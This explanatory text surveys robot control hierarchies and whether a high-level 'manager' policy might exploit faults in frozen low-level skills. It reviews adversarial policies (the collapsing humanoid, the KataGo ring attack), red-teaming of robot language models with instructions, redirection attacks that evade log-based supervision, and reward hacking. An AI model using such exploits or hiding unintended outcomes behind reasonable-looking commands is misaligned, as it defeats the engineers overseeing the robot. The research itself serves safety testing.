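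Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that adversarial retraining did help the real humanoid. In 20 attempts on each terrain, the robot succeeded 85% of the time on stairs and 95% on grass, compared with 45% and 80% using a controller trained under random disturbances. It also completed a 48-second dance, whereas with the other controller it stopped after 26 seconds.

Controllers that the adversary attacked constantly during training moved so cautiously that, when undisturbed, they performed worse than controllers trained on random disturbances. Penalizing the adversary for each disturbance prevented much of this, but if the penalty was too high, the adversary interfered so rarely that the controller learned little from it.

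Engineers can also filter the skill's inputs without changing the skill itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write attacks and defences around a fixed G1 walking policy in simulation. Without a defence, 30 of the 40 attacks disrupted the walk. The defending agent fixed particular weaknesses, but later attacks got past its fixes.

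### How an adversary differs from a manager

An adversary and a manager can be the same kind of network, trained by the same algorithm on top of the same frozen skill. They differ in their rewards and in what they can control.

*GenTrack* (2026) trains a generator of reference motions for a humanoid, rewarding it more when a fixed controller can carry out the motions accurately and without unexpected falls. Reversing the sign of that reward would make the generator an adversary without changing its access to the robot. Most high-level policies are between these two cases, because their reward neither encourages controller failures nor does much to prevent them.

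An adversary's access matters just as much. The humanoid adversary altered sensor readings, terrain heights, motor actions and torques, none of which a manager normally controls. It succeeded every time against two controllers, which shows that the skills are fragile but not that a manager could break them. The command-only attack on ANYmal's stronger controller failed, and among the attacks on that controller it was the most similar to what a manager can do.

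An adversary can also miss flaws that a manager would find. If it is rewarded for falls, it gains no reward for discovering a useful slide or a way of rolling across a football pitch. Shi and colleagues redirected the search by changing the weights in the reward, and their adversaries learned to make the robot's body hit its own leg or to push a knee motor beyond its torque limit. To test a skill for flaws that a manager could exploit, engineers could give an adversary only the manager's commands, at their full range and rate, and reward it for each fault that the designers care about. None of these studies ran that test over the full range of commands.

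Restricting an attacker to legitimate inputs does not always make a robot safe. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used only ordinary task requests to make a humanoid collide, although they targeted an optimization-based safety filter, not a learned walking skill. In games, an opponent can defeat a learned policy without tampering with its sensors or motors.

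## Ordinary moves and instructions that make learned policies fail

Early attacks on learned policies tampered with what the policy sensed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained networks to play four Atari games from the screen image, then shifted the brightness of every pixel very slightly in whichever direction most weakened the network's preference for its chosen action. In many cases, a shift of a thousandth of the full brightness range, too small to register in an image with the usual 256 levels, cut the score by half or more. A manager can only send commands, so attacks that use a policy's ordinary inputs are closer to the manager's situation.

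### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could do similar damage just by moving in the policy's view. They used simulated contests between pairs of robots, mostly humanoids. Another team had already trained the policies for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which each policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze one policy, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing.

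When the victim's policy is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as a manager does when it trains over a frozen skill. The manager sends commands directly to the skill, but the adversary has to influence the victim through physical contact or through what the victim sees.

In one contest, the victim runs for a finish line and the opponent tries to block it. An opponent trained by self-play won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time, even though it never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the victim fell over without the two robots touching.

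Gleave and colleagues then made the runner blind to its opponent by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The normal opponent's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the blind runner won 99% of the time against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through its posture alone. This comes close to the decisive test for exploitation, because the adversary's gains vanished once it could no longer trigger the fault. However, nobody retrained the adversary against the blind runner.

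Gleave and colleagues also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that went limp. Each won less than 1% of these games and of the sumo contests, so an unfamiliar posture was not enough to win them. In a penalty shoot-out, each won 30% to 50% of the time.

They also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during normal games, and used it to measure how unusual the activity was against each opponent. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly less unusual. Both opponents thus took the runner's network about equally far from normal, yet the adversary won 86% of the time and the random opponent hardly ever won. A measure of how far off-distribution a skill is operating may be just as poor at separating harmless commands from dangerous ones.

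A contest's rules can prevent some attacks. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than opponents trained by self-play did.

The adversary did much worse still when both sumo players were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the ant victim receives only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for the humanoid, so the adversary has fewer numbers to combine in a harmful way. If the same holds for commands, a skill that takes three speeds should be harder to break than one that takes a latent vector of 128 numbers. But the difference between the two sumo games could also come from the players' bodies,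 since a low robot with four legs may be harder to topple.

Further training protected the runner against this adversary but not against new ones trained the same way. After the runner practised against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. If the runner practised only against the adversary, it forgot how to deal with normal opponents. If it practised against both, the normal opponent still won 57% of the time, up from 48%. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first had, but they had to change their approach, lying flat on the ground where the runner would trip over them.

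### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoids were mediocre athletes, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a stronger policy would have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible replies. How well KataGo plays depends largely on the number of steps in that search, called visits.

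The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first successful strategy lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This strategy won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

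Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the search against the patched program and found a new adversary that gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

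This adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a KataGo program more than 90% of the time. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo for years by then, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had found the weakness.

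Ordinary use is therefore a weak test of a policy, even with many skilled users. The search that found the ring strategy used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Training a manager might be a search of similar relative size when the low-level controller is a small walking skill, but the search in Go had a strong signal to follow because every blunder by KataGo brought the adversary closer to a win.

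### Defences that stop only the old attack

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. A later network won all 50 of its games against the original adversary with just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

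In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues followed up by testing three defences. The first was a 2024 version of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and KataGo took turns improving against each other. The third was a program built around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's usual network was missing rings because it processes the board in small patches. They trained new adversaries against each program. The table gives results at 65,536 visits.

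| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three of these adversaries captured rings, with variations in shape that a person would barely notice. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary almost every time, but the final one's variation still defeated it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated fault in the 2023 network. It needlessly gave away two stones, then lost because it couldn't recapture under the rules against repeating a position. The adversary that exploited this fault won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as the victim.

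The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 visits, but its win rate stalled at 4% when the program used 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for the 2023 network, which lost 65% of games to a new ring attack at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. A walking skill has no equivalent of visits, because it computes one action and sends it to the motors.

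Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that the difficulty lies in attacks nobody has found yet. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. This suggests that engineers can fairly easily repair a robot's skill against one trained manager's bad commands. Testing the repaired skill with that manager then does little to predict how it will handle the next one, which may exploit a variation of the same fault.

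In a later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with conventional ones and lowered a measure of the ring attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They used 24 recorded games and did not train a new adversary. The programs in the table above had also resisted old attacks, so this result does not show that the network would resist a new one. KataGo began moving its own training to transformer networks in August 2026, but this change alone seems unlikely to remove the weakness, given how Tseng and colleagues' transformer fared.

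Retraining can also fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained victims in the strategy game StarCraft II against three fixed adversaries. The training never converged and substantially affected the victims' play even without an adversarial attack.

### Searching for instructions that fail

Skills that take commands in language have a far larger set of ordinary inputs. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, searched for reasonable requests that a robot fails to carry out. For a policy π and a set of instructions c₁ to c_N, they minimize

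R(π, c₁) + … + R(π, c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N).

Here R is the success rate on an instruction, and Div measures how varied the instructions are. Each instruction must describe a task the robot trained on and that is possible in the current scene. Without this condition, the search could succeed trivially with an instruction to open a drawer that isn't there.

The search uses a vision-language model, which receives a picture of the scene and a bare description of the task, such as "open drawer", and writes a list of challenging instructions. Karnik and colleagues sample five lists and keep the most varied one. A simulated robot tries each instruction, and the ones it fails to carry out go back to the model as examples for the next round.

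Karnik and colleagues tested the policy 3D-Diffuser on two sets of simulated tasks. On CALVIN, whose training instructions were written by people, its success rate fell from 90% on those instructions to 53% on the new ones. On RLBench, whose training instructions came from templates, it fell from 79% to 3%. They suggest that the templates' uniform wording left the policy unable to handle other phrasings. Instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail often made a second policy fail too, although the search for new instructions had not used the second policy's results.

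Much of this damage occurred without the search. When a language model rephrased the CALVIN instructions, success fell to 66.9%, which accounted for more than half of the total drop. The fall to 3% on RLBench also came before any feedback about failures, because Karnik and colleagues saw no need to refine instructions that already caused so many failures. The model was still asked for challenging wording, so these were not typical commands. But a manager that rephrases subtasks could cause similar failures without being rewarded for them in training.

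Some of the failures may not be the robot's fault. One original instruction was to slide a pink block to the left, and its replacement was to move the block to the left side of the table. A robot that carried out the second instruction correctly might fail a test written for the first. Karnik and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep the instructions feasible. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a more careful process to build its test set. One language model writes the paraphrases, a second checks that each one keeps the original meaning, and a numerical comparison of the sentences filters them further.

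*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a more targeted attack, which searches for small changes to an instruction that preserve the stated command but lead the robot to a different outcome chosen by the attacker. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot fails the original task and ends in the attacker's target state. The tests include only cases in which the robot can do both tasks when asked directly, so lack of ability cannot explain the result. The attack worked on models with several different designs.

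That result matters for anyone who plans to supervise a robot by reading its manager's commands. If some wording causes an outcome that the words do not describe, a manager that received more reward for that outcome could in principle learn to use the wording, and the log would contain only reasonable requests. The attack did not arise this way, though, because its search explicitly targeted the wrong outcome.

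### Rephrasing without an attacker

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how robots perform when nobody is trying to make them fail. *Colosseum V2* (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, on one-armed and two-armed tasks. The table shows how much of its usual success the model lost, on average, in the two-armed tasks.

| Instruction given to the robot | Relative loss of success |
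|---|---|
| The same request in other words | 63.6% |
| None | 72.2% |
| A request for a different task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

A correct instruction in unfamiliar words was thus barely more useful than no instruction. A robot with no instruction can sometimes succeed because the task is clear from the scene. The performance of ACT, another policy in the same benchmark, fell by less than 1% when the wording changed. *Colosseum V2* suggests that ACT ignores language, so stable performance under rephrasing does not prove that a skill can interpret its commands.

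*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found more evidence that learned policies can be insensitive to their instructions. It replaced the nouns in the instructions to four policies, then checked whether the robot still completed the original task. For two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the new nouns had only a limited effect on completion in three of the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a popular benchmark for robot arms. Random sentences reduced completion more than new nouns did, so the policies were not ignoring language altogether. But if a robot fetches the usual object whichever one the instruction names, a high-level policy may be unable to correct a mistake by naming a different object.

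The size of the problem varies between models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested released models on paraphrased LIBERO instructions without retraining them, and attributes the differences to how heavily each model relies on the exact wording of its training instructions. The models that handled new wording best did not always handle changes to the scene best, and their ranking on language depended on how the testers produced the paraphrases. Success in familiar conditions was also a poor guide to robustness. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which covers many kinds of disturbance besides language, two models that succeeded 94% and 95% of the time in normal conditions succeeded 58% and 50% of the time, respectively, under disturbance.

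Failures caused by innocent rephrasing are drift, since the manager gains nothing from them. Training the manager on task success should reduce these failures, because it would favour wording that works. A language model that plans for a robot but has not been trained on task success gets no such correction.

### What a manager stands to gain

In most of these searches, the victim's failure directly served the objective. The instruction searches had failure as their stated objective. In Go and the humanoid contests, the adversary was rewarded for winning, as any player would be. Since it could win only if the victim did not, any mistake by the victim could help the adversary win.

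The contests are still useful evidence about exploitation, because nobody told the adversary how to win and its reward had no term for confusing the runner. It learned to lie on the ground because that won more often than blocking did. An optimizer with an ordinary reward can evidently find a bizarre fault in a frozen network if exploiting the fault increases that reward. How often this is true of a robot's learned skills is an open question.

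A manager should usually gain less from making its skill fail than an opponent would in a contest, because the manager and the skill share a body. If the skill drops a box, the manager's task suffers too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes how, in games where both players can gain, an adversary trained only to lower its partner's score will make both players do badly, which the paper calls self-sabotage. Such an adversary finds failures that a player pursuing its own reward would avoid. Many attacks on skills probably find failures of this kind. For example, an adversary rewarded for falls might steer a robot off a kerb, but a manager rewarded for delivering a parcel would lose its reward if it did so.

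That objection does not apply to faults that help with the task. Sliding on its shins helps a robot's manager if the robot arrives sooner, just as collapsing helped the humanoid in its contest. For such faults, the contests are better evidence than attacks rewarded only for damage, because the optimizer in the contests was rewarded for its own success.

Training coverage also affects how far the results carry over. The runner had practised only against opponents that were trying to play well, so it would rarely have seen one collapsed on the ground. Training a walking skill on random speeds covers its command range much more evenly, which may partly explain why an adversary limited to commands could not topple ANYmal's stronger controller. Skills that take sentences as commands are more like the runner, because no training set comes close to covering everything a manager could write.

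### A manager written by a language model

HuGo, the September 2026 system in which a language model writes the manager as a program, is an example of a search with an ordinary objective. Choi and colleagues ran it over two frozen skills for the Unitree G1 humanoid: one they trained themselves, and SONIC, an existing skill trained on a large collection of human movements. Each command has ten numbers, for the robot's movement and heading, the positions of both hands, and body height. The language model receives a description of the task, the observations and the limits on commands, but no example programs.

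Before each edit, the model receives the recorded numbers and up to ten video frames from a trial. The system tests each new program from 100 starting positions and allows up to seven improvements, with three attempts at each. For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained a neural network manager over their own skill, using the same observations and commands and a hand-designed reward for each task.

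| Task | Program over their own skill | Program over SONIC | Trained network over their own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under low gates | 100% | not tested | 11.3% |
| Pass through narrow gates | 96.2% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Push a button | 80.0% | 85.8% | 7.3% |
| Push a box to a target | 89.3% | 61.8% | 1.7% |
| Lift a box | 75.9% | 24.9% | 0% |

The comparison favors the programs because their figures are for the best of ten, while the networks' figures are averages over three training runs. Even so, a single program succeeded 43.9% of the time on average across the tasks and both skills, far more often than the networks. The networks learned to act on objects but not to work in stages. In the box-pushing task, for example, the network often brought the box to its target and then pushed it straight off.

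The problems Choi and colleagues describe all reduced the manager's success, and they report no command that raised it by making a skill misbehave. Both skills struggled to press firmly enough on a box to hold it, so it slipped during lifting. The programs also tended to move the hands directly to the width of the box without first leaving clearance. With the more accurate skill, the hands only brushed the sides, but SONIC's hand positions were off by about 4 centimetres, and it knocked the box off its stand.

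The language model detected that the box had fallen but did not identify the path of the arms as the cause. After the researchers added a short hint about the geometry, success with SONIC rose from 24.9% to 72.3%. The search had missed commands that avoided the fault, even though they were already available and would have greatly improved success. It could just as easily have missed commands that would exploit a fault.

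On the real robot, the search did work around a weakness. One button-pushing program succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on hardware, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. The model changed the code so that the hand aimed past the button, then made it aim further past and press for longer. After three improvements, the program succeeded in 90% of trials.

The manager had learned how the skill would distort its commands, so the commands it sent no longer matched the movements they were meant to produce. It was correcting for the skill's error, not exploiting it, because the error was lowering the success rate and a more accurate skill would have made the correction unnecessary. However, the manager now depended on that error. If engineers later fixed the skill and left the manager unchanged, the hand would press several centimetres too far.

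The lack of observed exploits in HuGo is only weak evidence that managers don't exploit faults. Each program went through at most 21 edits, whereas training a network involves tens of thousands of updates. A language model also tends to propose plans that a person would, such as approach, align and press, and is unlikely to try switching the turn command back and forth ten times a second. Choi and colleagues measured success but not foot slip, torque or contact force, so their results can't distinguish a program that succeeded by straining the robot from one that succeeded gently.

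## Evidence that learned skills restrain a manager

A frozen skill can also make a robot behave better. Sleiman and colleagues trained a single network with no skill beneath it, and it learned to kick its box to the goal, whereas their managers learned to carry the box. A wider set of comparisons supports the same conclusion.

### Blending four skills

In *SkillBlender*, Kuang, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained four skills for the Unitree H1, a humanoid about 1.7 metres tall: walking at a commanded velocity, reaching for a point with each wrist, squatting to a commanded height, and stepping onto chosen spots on the floor. They froze these skills and trained a manager for each of eight simulated tasks. The manager runs two or three skills at once. It sends each skill a command and sets the weight of that skill's output at each joint.

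The managers' rewards had only one or two terms. For reaching two distant points, the reward was 5·exp(−4d), where d is the distance between the wrists and their targets. It did not penalize the robot for leaning far over or straining its motors.

With the same rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning without skills succeeded at five of the eight tasks, and the blended skills succeeded at all eight. The table covers the five tasks at which both succeeded, and each pair lists the figure without skills first.

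| Task | Average tilt | Joint torque (N·m) | Joint power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two distant points | 13.9° → 2.6° | 23.4 → 13.5 | 36.9 → 20.2 |
| Press a button | 27.0° → 2.3° | 31.7 → 16.8 | 39.8 → 20.3 |
| Close a cabinet | 19.1° → 6.8° | 37.2 → 13.6 | 65.4 → 16.0 |
| Lift a package | 8.8° → 3.6° | 32.2 → 21.0 | 32.2 → 15.1 |
| Carry a package | 19.0° → 2.5° | 44.5 → 21.3 | 53.0 → 28.9 |

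The skills cut torque by between 35% and 63%, although the manager was not rewarded for gentle movement. Kuang and colleagues call the behaviour without skills severe reward hacking. The extreme movements seem to have been unnecessary, since in the reaching task the hands ended 1.6 centimetres from their targets without skills and 2.1 centimetres with them. Training without skills apparently settled on the first movements that worked, while the skills made natural movements the easiest to find.

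The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having two layers, because only the skills were trained with rewards for a good gait and other terms that regularize movement. The networks without skills might also have moved well if their rewards had included these terms. Still, designers who use skills have to tune the terms only once, and the benefit carries over to eight new tasks.

The benefit also varied between robots. On the smaller Unitree G1, the average tilt in the reaching task was 12.3° with skills and 12.6° without them.

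### Where the restraint comes from

A badly trained skill carries its faults into new tasks. One comparison system used a single frozen skill, the reaching policy trained without any pretrained skills. That policy had leaned by 13.9° on average. When a manager used it to lift a package, the robot tilted by an average of 65° and failed. When the network with no skill beneath it controlled the robot, the robot tilted by 8.8° and succeeded.

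The restraint also depends on how the manager can combine the skills. For each joint, SkillBlender turns the manager's raw weights w₁, w₂, … into shares:

share of skill i = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + …).

The shares add up to 1, so the joint's target always lies between the targets of the individual skills. Each raw weight is between 0 and 1, so the manager can never switch a skill off completely. With two skills, neither share can fall below 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

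Kuang and colleagues removed this formula and used the raw weights directly. If both skills set a knee's target to 0.5 radians, the manager could now set it anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot still carried the package successfully, but its average torque rose from 21.3 to 39.9 newton metres. The skills and the reward had not changed, so frozen skills alone had not kept the movement gentle. The tennis managers of Zhang and colleagues behaved in much the same way without their limit on latent commands. In the box-pushing task, removing the formula raised torque from 15.0 to 50.6 newton metres and the robot failed, which looks more like drift.

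Skills that accept more expressive commands also restrained the manager less. With a skill network that imitates whole-body human poses, the manager succeeded at reaching and carrying, but the robot tilted by 12° while reaching and 15° while carrying. Another imitation skill, which controls the upper and lower body separately, kept the tilt to 3° and 5° but left the package about 40 centimetres from its goal.

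Gentle movement alone does not show that a system works. A manager that could run only one skill at a time kept the average tilt below 2° in every task but failed all eight. When shooting a football, the blended skills used more power than any other method (93 watts, compared with 55 without skills), but only they got the ball close enough to its target.

### Skills that override a command

Some skills restrain a manager more directly, by not doing what it commands. In *Loco-Loco-RL*, Dowdy, Reizian and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a walking skill for the Robotis OP3, a small humanoid, with a cheap sensor that measures the distance to the ground at 64 points in front of the robot. On rough ground, the real robot often slowed down near large changes in height or stepped away from them. Sometimes it did not follow the commanded velocity at all, and it stayed upright.

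The skill learned to do this without an explicit rule. Its reward gives a weight of 7 to matching the commanded linear speed, 5 to matching the turning speed and 10 to a regular gait. A robot that ignores a command to walk forward loses only the linear speed reward and perhaps some of the gait reward, but if it falls and the episode ends, it loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. A skill trained this way can therefore learn to ignore such a command near a ledge, so a manager that accidentally commands a step over the edge might do no harm.

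Dowdy and colleagues do not report how often the robot ignored its commands. They describe its caution as the system's main limitation, because it also kept the robot off terrain they wanted it to cross. The protection probably also depends on direction, because the sensor faces forward. A command to walk sideways or backwards could take the robot over a ledge that the skill could not detect.

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Generate, Track, Improve*, deliberately built a similar response into a larger system. One network takes a commanded speed and images from two depth cameras and plans the next 1.24 seconds of whole-body movement, which a second network carries out. The robot, a Unitree G1, slows down before stairs and boxes regardless of the commanded speed, then returns to that speed afterwards. On hardware, it climbed stairs after approaching them at commanded speeds of up to 2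 metres per second.

The reward for obeying the speed command is

sin(πTᵏ/2) · exp(−|v − v_command|/σ).

T measures how well the planned movement fits the terrain, from 0 (very poor) to 1 (perfect), and k and σ are constants. If the plan would put a foot through a step, T is low and the first factor is close to zero, so matching the commanded speed earns almost nothing. The planner earns the full reward for speed only when the planned movement fits the terrain.

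A manager trained over such a skill could learn to work around it. Dowdy and colleagues found that their robot generally moved less than commanded, even on flat ground. If a skill delivers 70% of the commanded speed, a manager that does better at 0.7 metres per second will learn to command 1.0. HuGo's button-pushing program learned the same kind of correction when it aimed past the button. A response triggered by a ledge would be harder to get around, but a manager rewarded for taking a short cut might learn to do so by approaching the ledge sideways. Neither study trained a manager to test this.

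### Skills that barely respond

A skill can also restrain a manager by responding weakly to every command. *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* (Gehring, Gopinath and colleagues, 2022) compared two skills that take latent commands, each trained on 20 minutes of recorded human movement. One was trained with CoMic, an earlier method that learns the command space and the skill together. The other was trained with the paper's own method, which learns the command space first, by compressing the recordings.

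One experiment compared CoMic with another learned low-level controller by sending each 256 random commands with a simulated humanoid in two different states, then measuring how similar the resulting motor actions were. CoMic's actions were more alike, especially when the humanoid was standing. Under a long series of random commands, the humanoid took steps in various directions with CoMic but stayed within a small area with the other controller. An untrained manager therefore already gets sensible movement from CoMic.

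The drawback of this restraint appeared when Gehring and colleagues rewarded managers for moving in a particular direction. The recordings included running only forwards and just one clip of walking backwards. CoMic did better at running forwards, but the other skill did substantially better in every other direction tested. On four harder tasks, such as crossing gaps and climbing stairs, managers using CoMic often learned faster at first but always finished with lower scores. Gehring and colleagues conclude that CoMic probably stays close to its data "at the expense of restricting high-level policy control".

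A simple bound describes the trade. Suppose that changing a command by one unit changes the motor action by at most L units, and that no two permitted commands are more than B units apart. Then in any given state

|S(s, c) − S(s, c′)| ≤ L·B.

If L is zero, the manager has no influence, so it can neither exploit the skill nor do the task. As L grows, the manager can use the skill for more tasks but can also trigger more of its faults. A small L doesn't guarantee safety, because small differences in action add up over many steps, and at the edge of a stair even one may determine whether the robot falls. A small L also doesn't remove faults that the skill has under every command.

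Gehring and colleagues also averaged their measurements over random commands in two states, so they could have missed a few commands that produce a violent response.

### How much a manager can gain by adjusting commands

A manager has little to gain from finding a skill's faults if adjusting the commands to that skill brings little extra reward. Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, measured this gain for publicly available walking policies in simulation. The robot had to reach a target up to about 2 metres away over rough ground, and an ordinary program commanded a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Li measured the gain as the mechanical work the robot could save if those commands were adjusted.

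The first diagnostic used 480 situations from runs of the Unitree Go2, a quadruped. Li replayed each one exactly, with the command at full strength, 90% and 75%, then let the ordinary program finish the trip. Picking the best of the three in hindsight reduced work by 5.21% without lowering the success rate or making the rest of the trip more than 10% longer.

A learned selector, which had to choose before seeing the outcome, saved only 0.68%. Some of that came from slowing down more often. When Li chose commands at random with the same frequencies as the selector, the saving was 0.13%. Matching the command to the situation therefore accounted for about 0.55%, with a 95% interval of 0.14% to 1.03%. The selector's predictions of relative work were off by an average of 11.6%, more than twice the saving it was meant to find.

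A larger test added small changes in heading and turning speed and used 960 situations for each of four combinations of robot and program. Li required the selector to save at least 1% compared with both the best fixed adjustment and the random mixture, and to rarely make a trip fail or run late. None of the four combinations passed. Two clearly fell short, and the evidence on the other two was inconclusive. For the H1 humanoid, the selector did 0.35% worse than multiplying every command by 0.9.

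The test could detect a useful signal. The selector passed the test on artificial data where the right choice saved 20% of the work and depended on something the selector could observe.

### Why a small gain weakens the incentive

Let c₀ be an ordinary command that causes no fault in state s. The most that any other command can add to the return is

H(s) = max Q(s, c) − Q(s, c₀),

where the maximum is over all commands available to the manager. A command that exploits a fault cannot gain more than H(s), so a penalty larger than H(s) for causing the fault is enough to make it unprofitable. In one of Li's experiments, the average trip with unadjusted commands took 135 joules. A saving of 5.2% would be 7 joules, and 0.55% would be less than 1. If falls or slips cost the equivalent of even 10 joules, few of the adjustments that Li tested would be worth a fall.

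A small gain is also hard to learn from. If a faulty command saves 0.5% of the work, but the work normally varies much more than that between trips, training needs many trials before it reliably favours that command. This is a good reason to expect little exploitation from a manager trained to save energy by modestly adjusting the commands sent to a competent walking skill.

The argument doesn't extend far beyond that case, because H(s) depends on the reward. A manager rewarded for speed could gain from a slide that wastes energy. Li's tests never commanded a higher speed than the ordinary program did, so they don't measure how much a manager could gain by going faster.

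They also covered only three commands at first and seven later. Adding commands can raise the maximum in H(s) but cannot lower it, so the best saving among three is a lower limit on what a manager free to choose any command could get. A manager that can reverse its turn command many times a second can do things Li never tried. It may also learn better than Li's selector did, because it can train on billions of commands. Li says the result does not prove that no learner could recover the full saving.

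### Average restraint and rare faults

A small average saving can hide large savings in some situations. An average of 5.2% could mean about 5% in every situation, or 52% in a tenth of them and nothing in the rest. A fault that halves the work in one situation in 1,000 would add only 0.05 percentage points to the average, too little for Li's test to detect. But a manager that often encounters that situation would save a lot of work by exploiting it.

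Severe faults can be just as hard to see in measurements of movement. Kuang and colleagues tested each task 20 times and averaged torque and tilt over whole runs. A fault that occurred in one run out of 50 would be absent from all 20 runs about two thirds of the time. If it did occur, a tenth of a second at 200 newton metres would raise the average torque of a ten-second run by only about 2 newton metres. Their skills did have faults of this general kind. A very unusual starting pose could prevent a skill from getting the robot moving properly.

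Training may not remove such a fault even when the fault hurts task performance. If a fall loses 500 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes, eliminating it raises the expected return by only 0.05 points. A manager could gain more than that by becoming slightly faster, even if this made the fall twice as likely. For rare falls, the failed command-only attack on ANYmal's stronger controller is better evidence than any of these averages, but only within the narrow range of speeds it covered.

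## Ways of keeping commands within what a skill has learned

The simplest way to keep a manager from sending unfamiliar commands is to restrict its output to familiar ones. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot with a powered wheel on each leg. The manager chooses forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a frozen skill converts them into joint and wheel movements fifty times a second.

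| Speed | Range in the skill's training | Manager's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Forward (m/s) | −2.5 to 2.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| Sideways (m/s) | −1.2 to 1.2 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| Turning (rad/s) | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.25 to 1.25 |

Many managers draw their commands from a normal distribution, which has no limits, so designers have to clip the result, as in the box-carrying system. Lee and colleagues used a Beta distribution instead, which only produces numbers x between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

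x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1).

The manager's network outputs the mean m and a second number n, which give α = mn and β = (1 − m)n. A larger n makes the choice less random. The command is a rescaled x. For example, the forward speed is −1 + 3x, so an x of 0.5 means 0.5 metres per second.

Commands cannot exceed these limits, however large the reward for doing so. The limits enclose only 31% of the volume of commands that the skill trained on, which leaves a margin. The lower limit on reverse speed is also meant to keep the robot facing the way its camera points. But the limits do not address faults at ordinary speeds, and Lee and colleagues did not train a manager without them, so nobody knows how much trouble the limits prevented.

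### Why separate limits are loose

Limiting each value in a command separately allows every combination of values within those limits. That suits Lee and colleagues' skill, because its training drew each speed independently, but it doesn't suit a skill trained on a few recorded movements.

Suppose that a skill's familiar commands form a ball that just touches every face of the cube of permitted commands. In n dimensions, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

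π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ(k + 1) is the factorial k! for a whole number k. The fraction is 79% for two numbers and 52% for three. For twelve, the size of the box-carrying command, it is π⁶/(4096 × 720), or about 0.03%. The manager could then choose from a region about 3,000 times as large as the familiar one. Real training data needn't form a ball, and a skill may cope with many combinations it has never met, so 0.03% is not an estimate of how many commands are safe. It does show how little a check on each number can establish.

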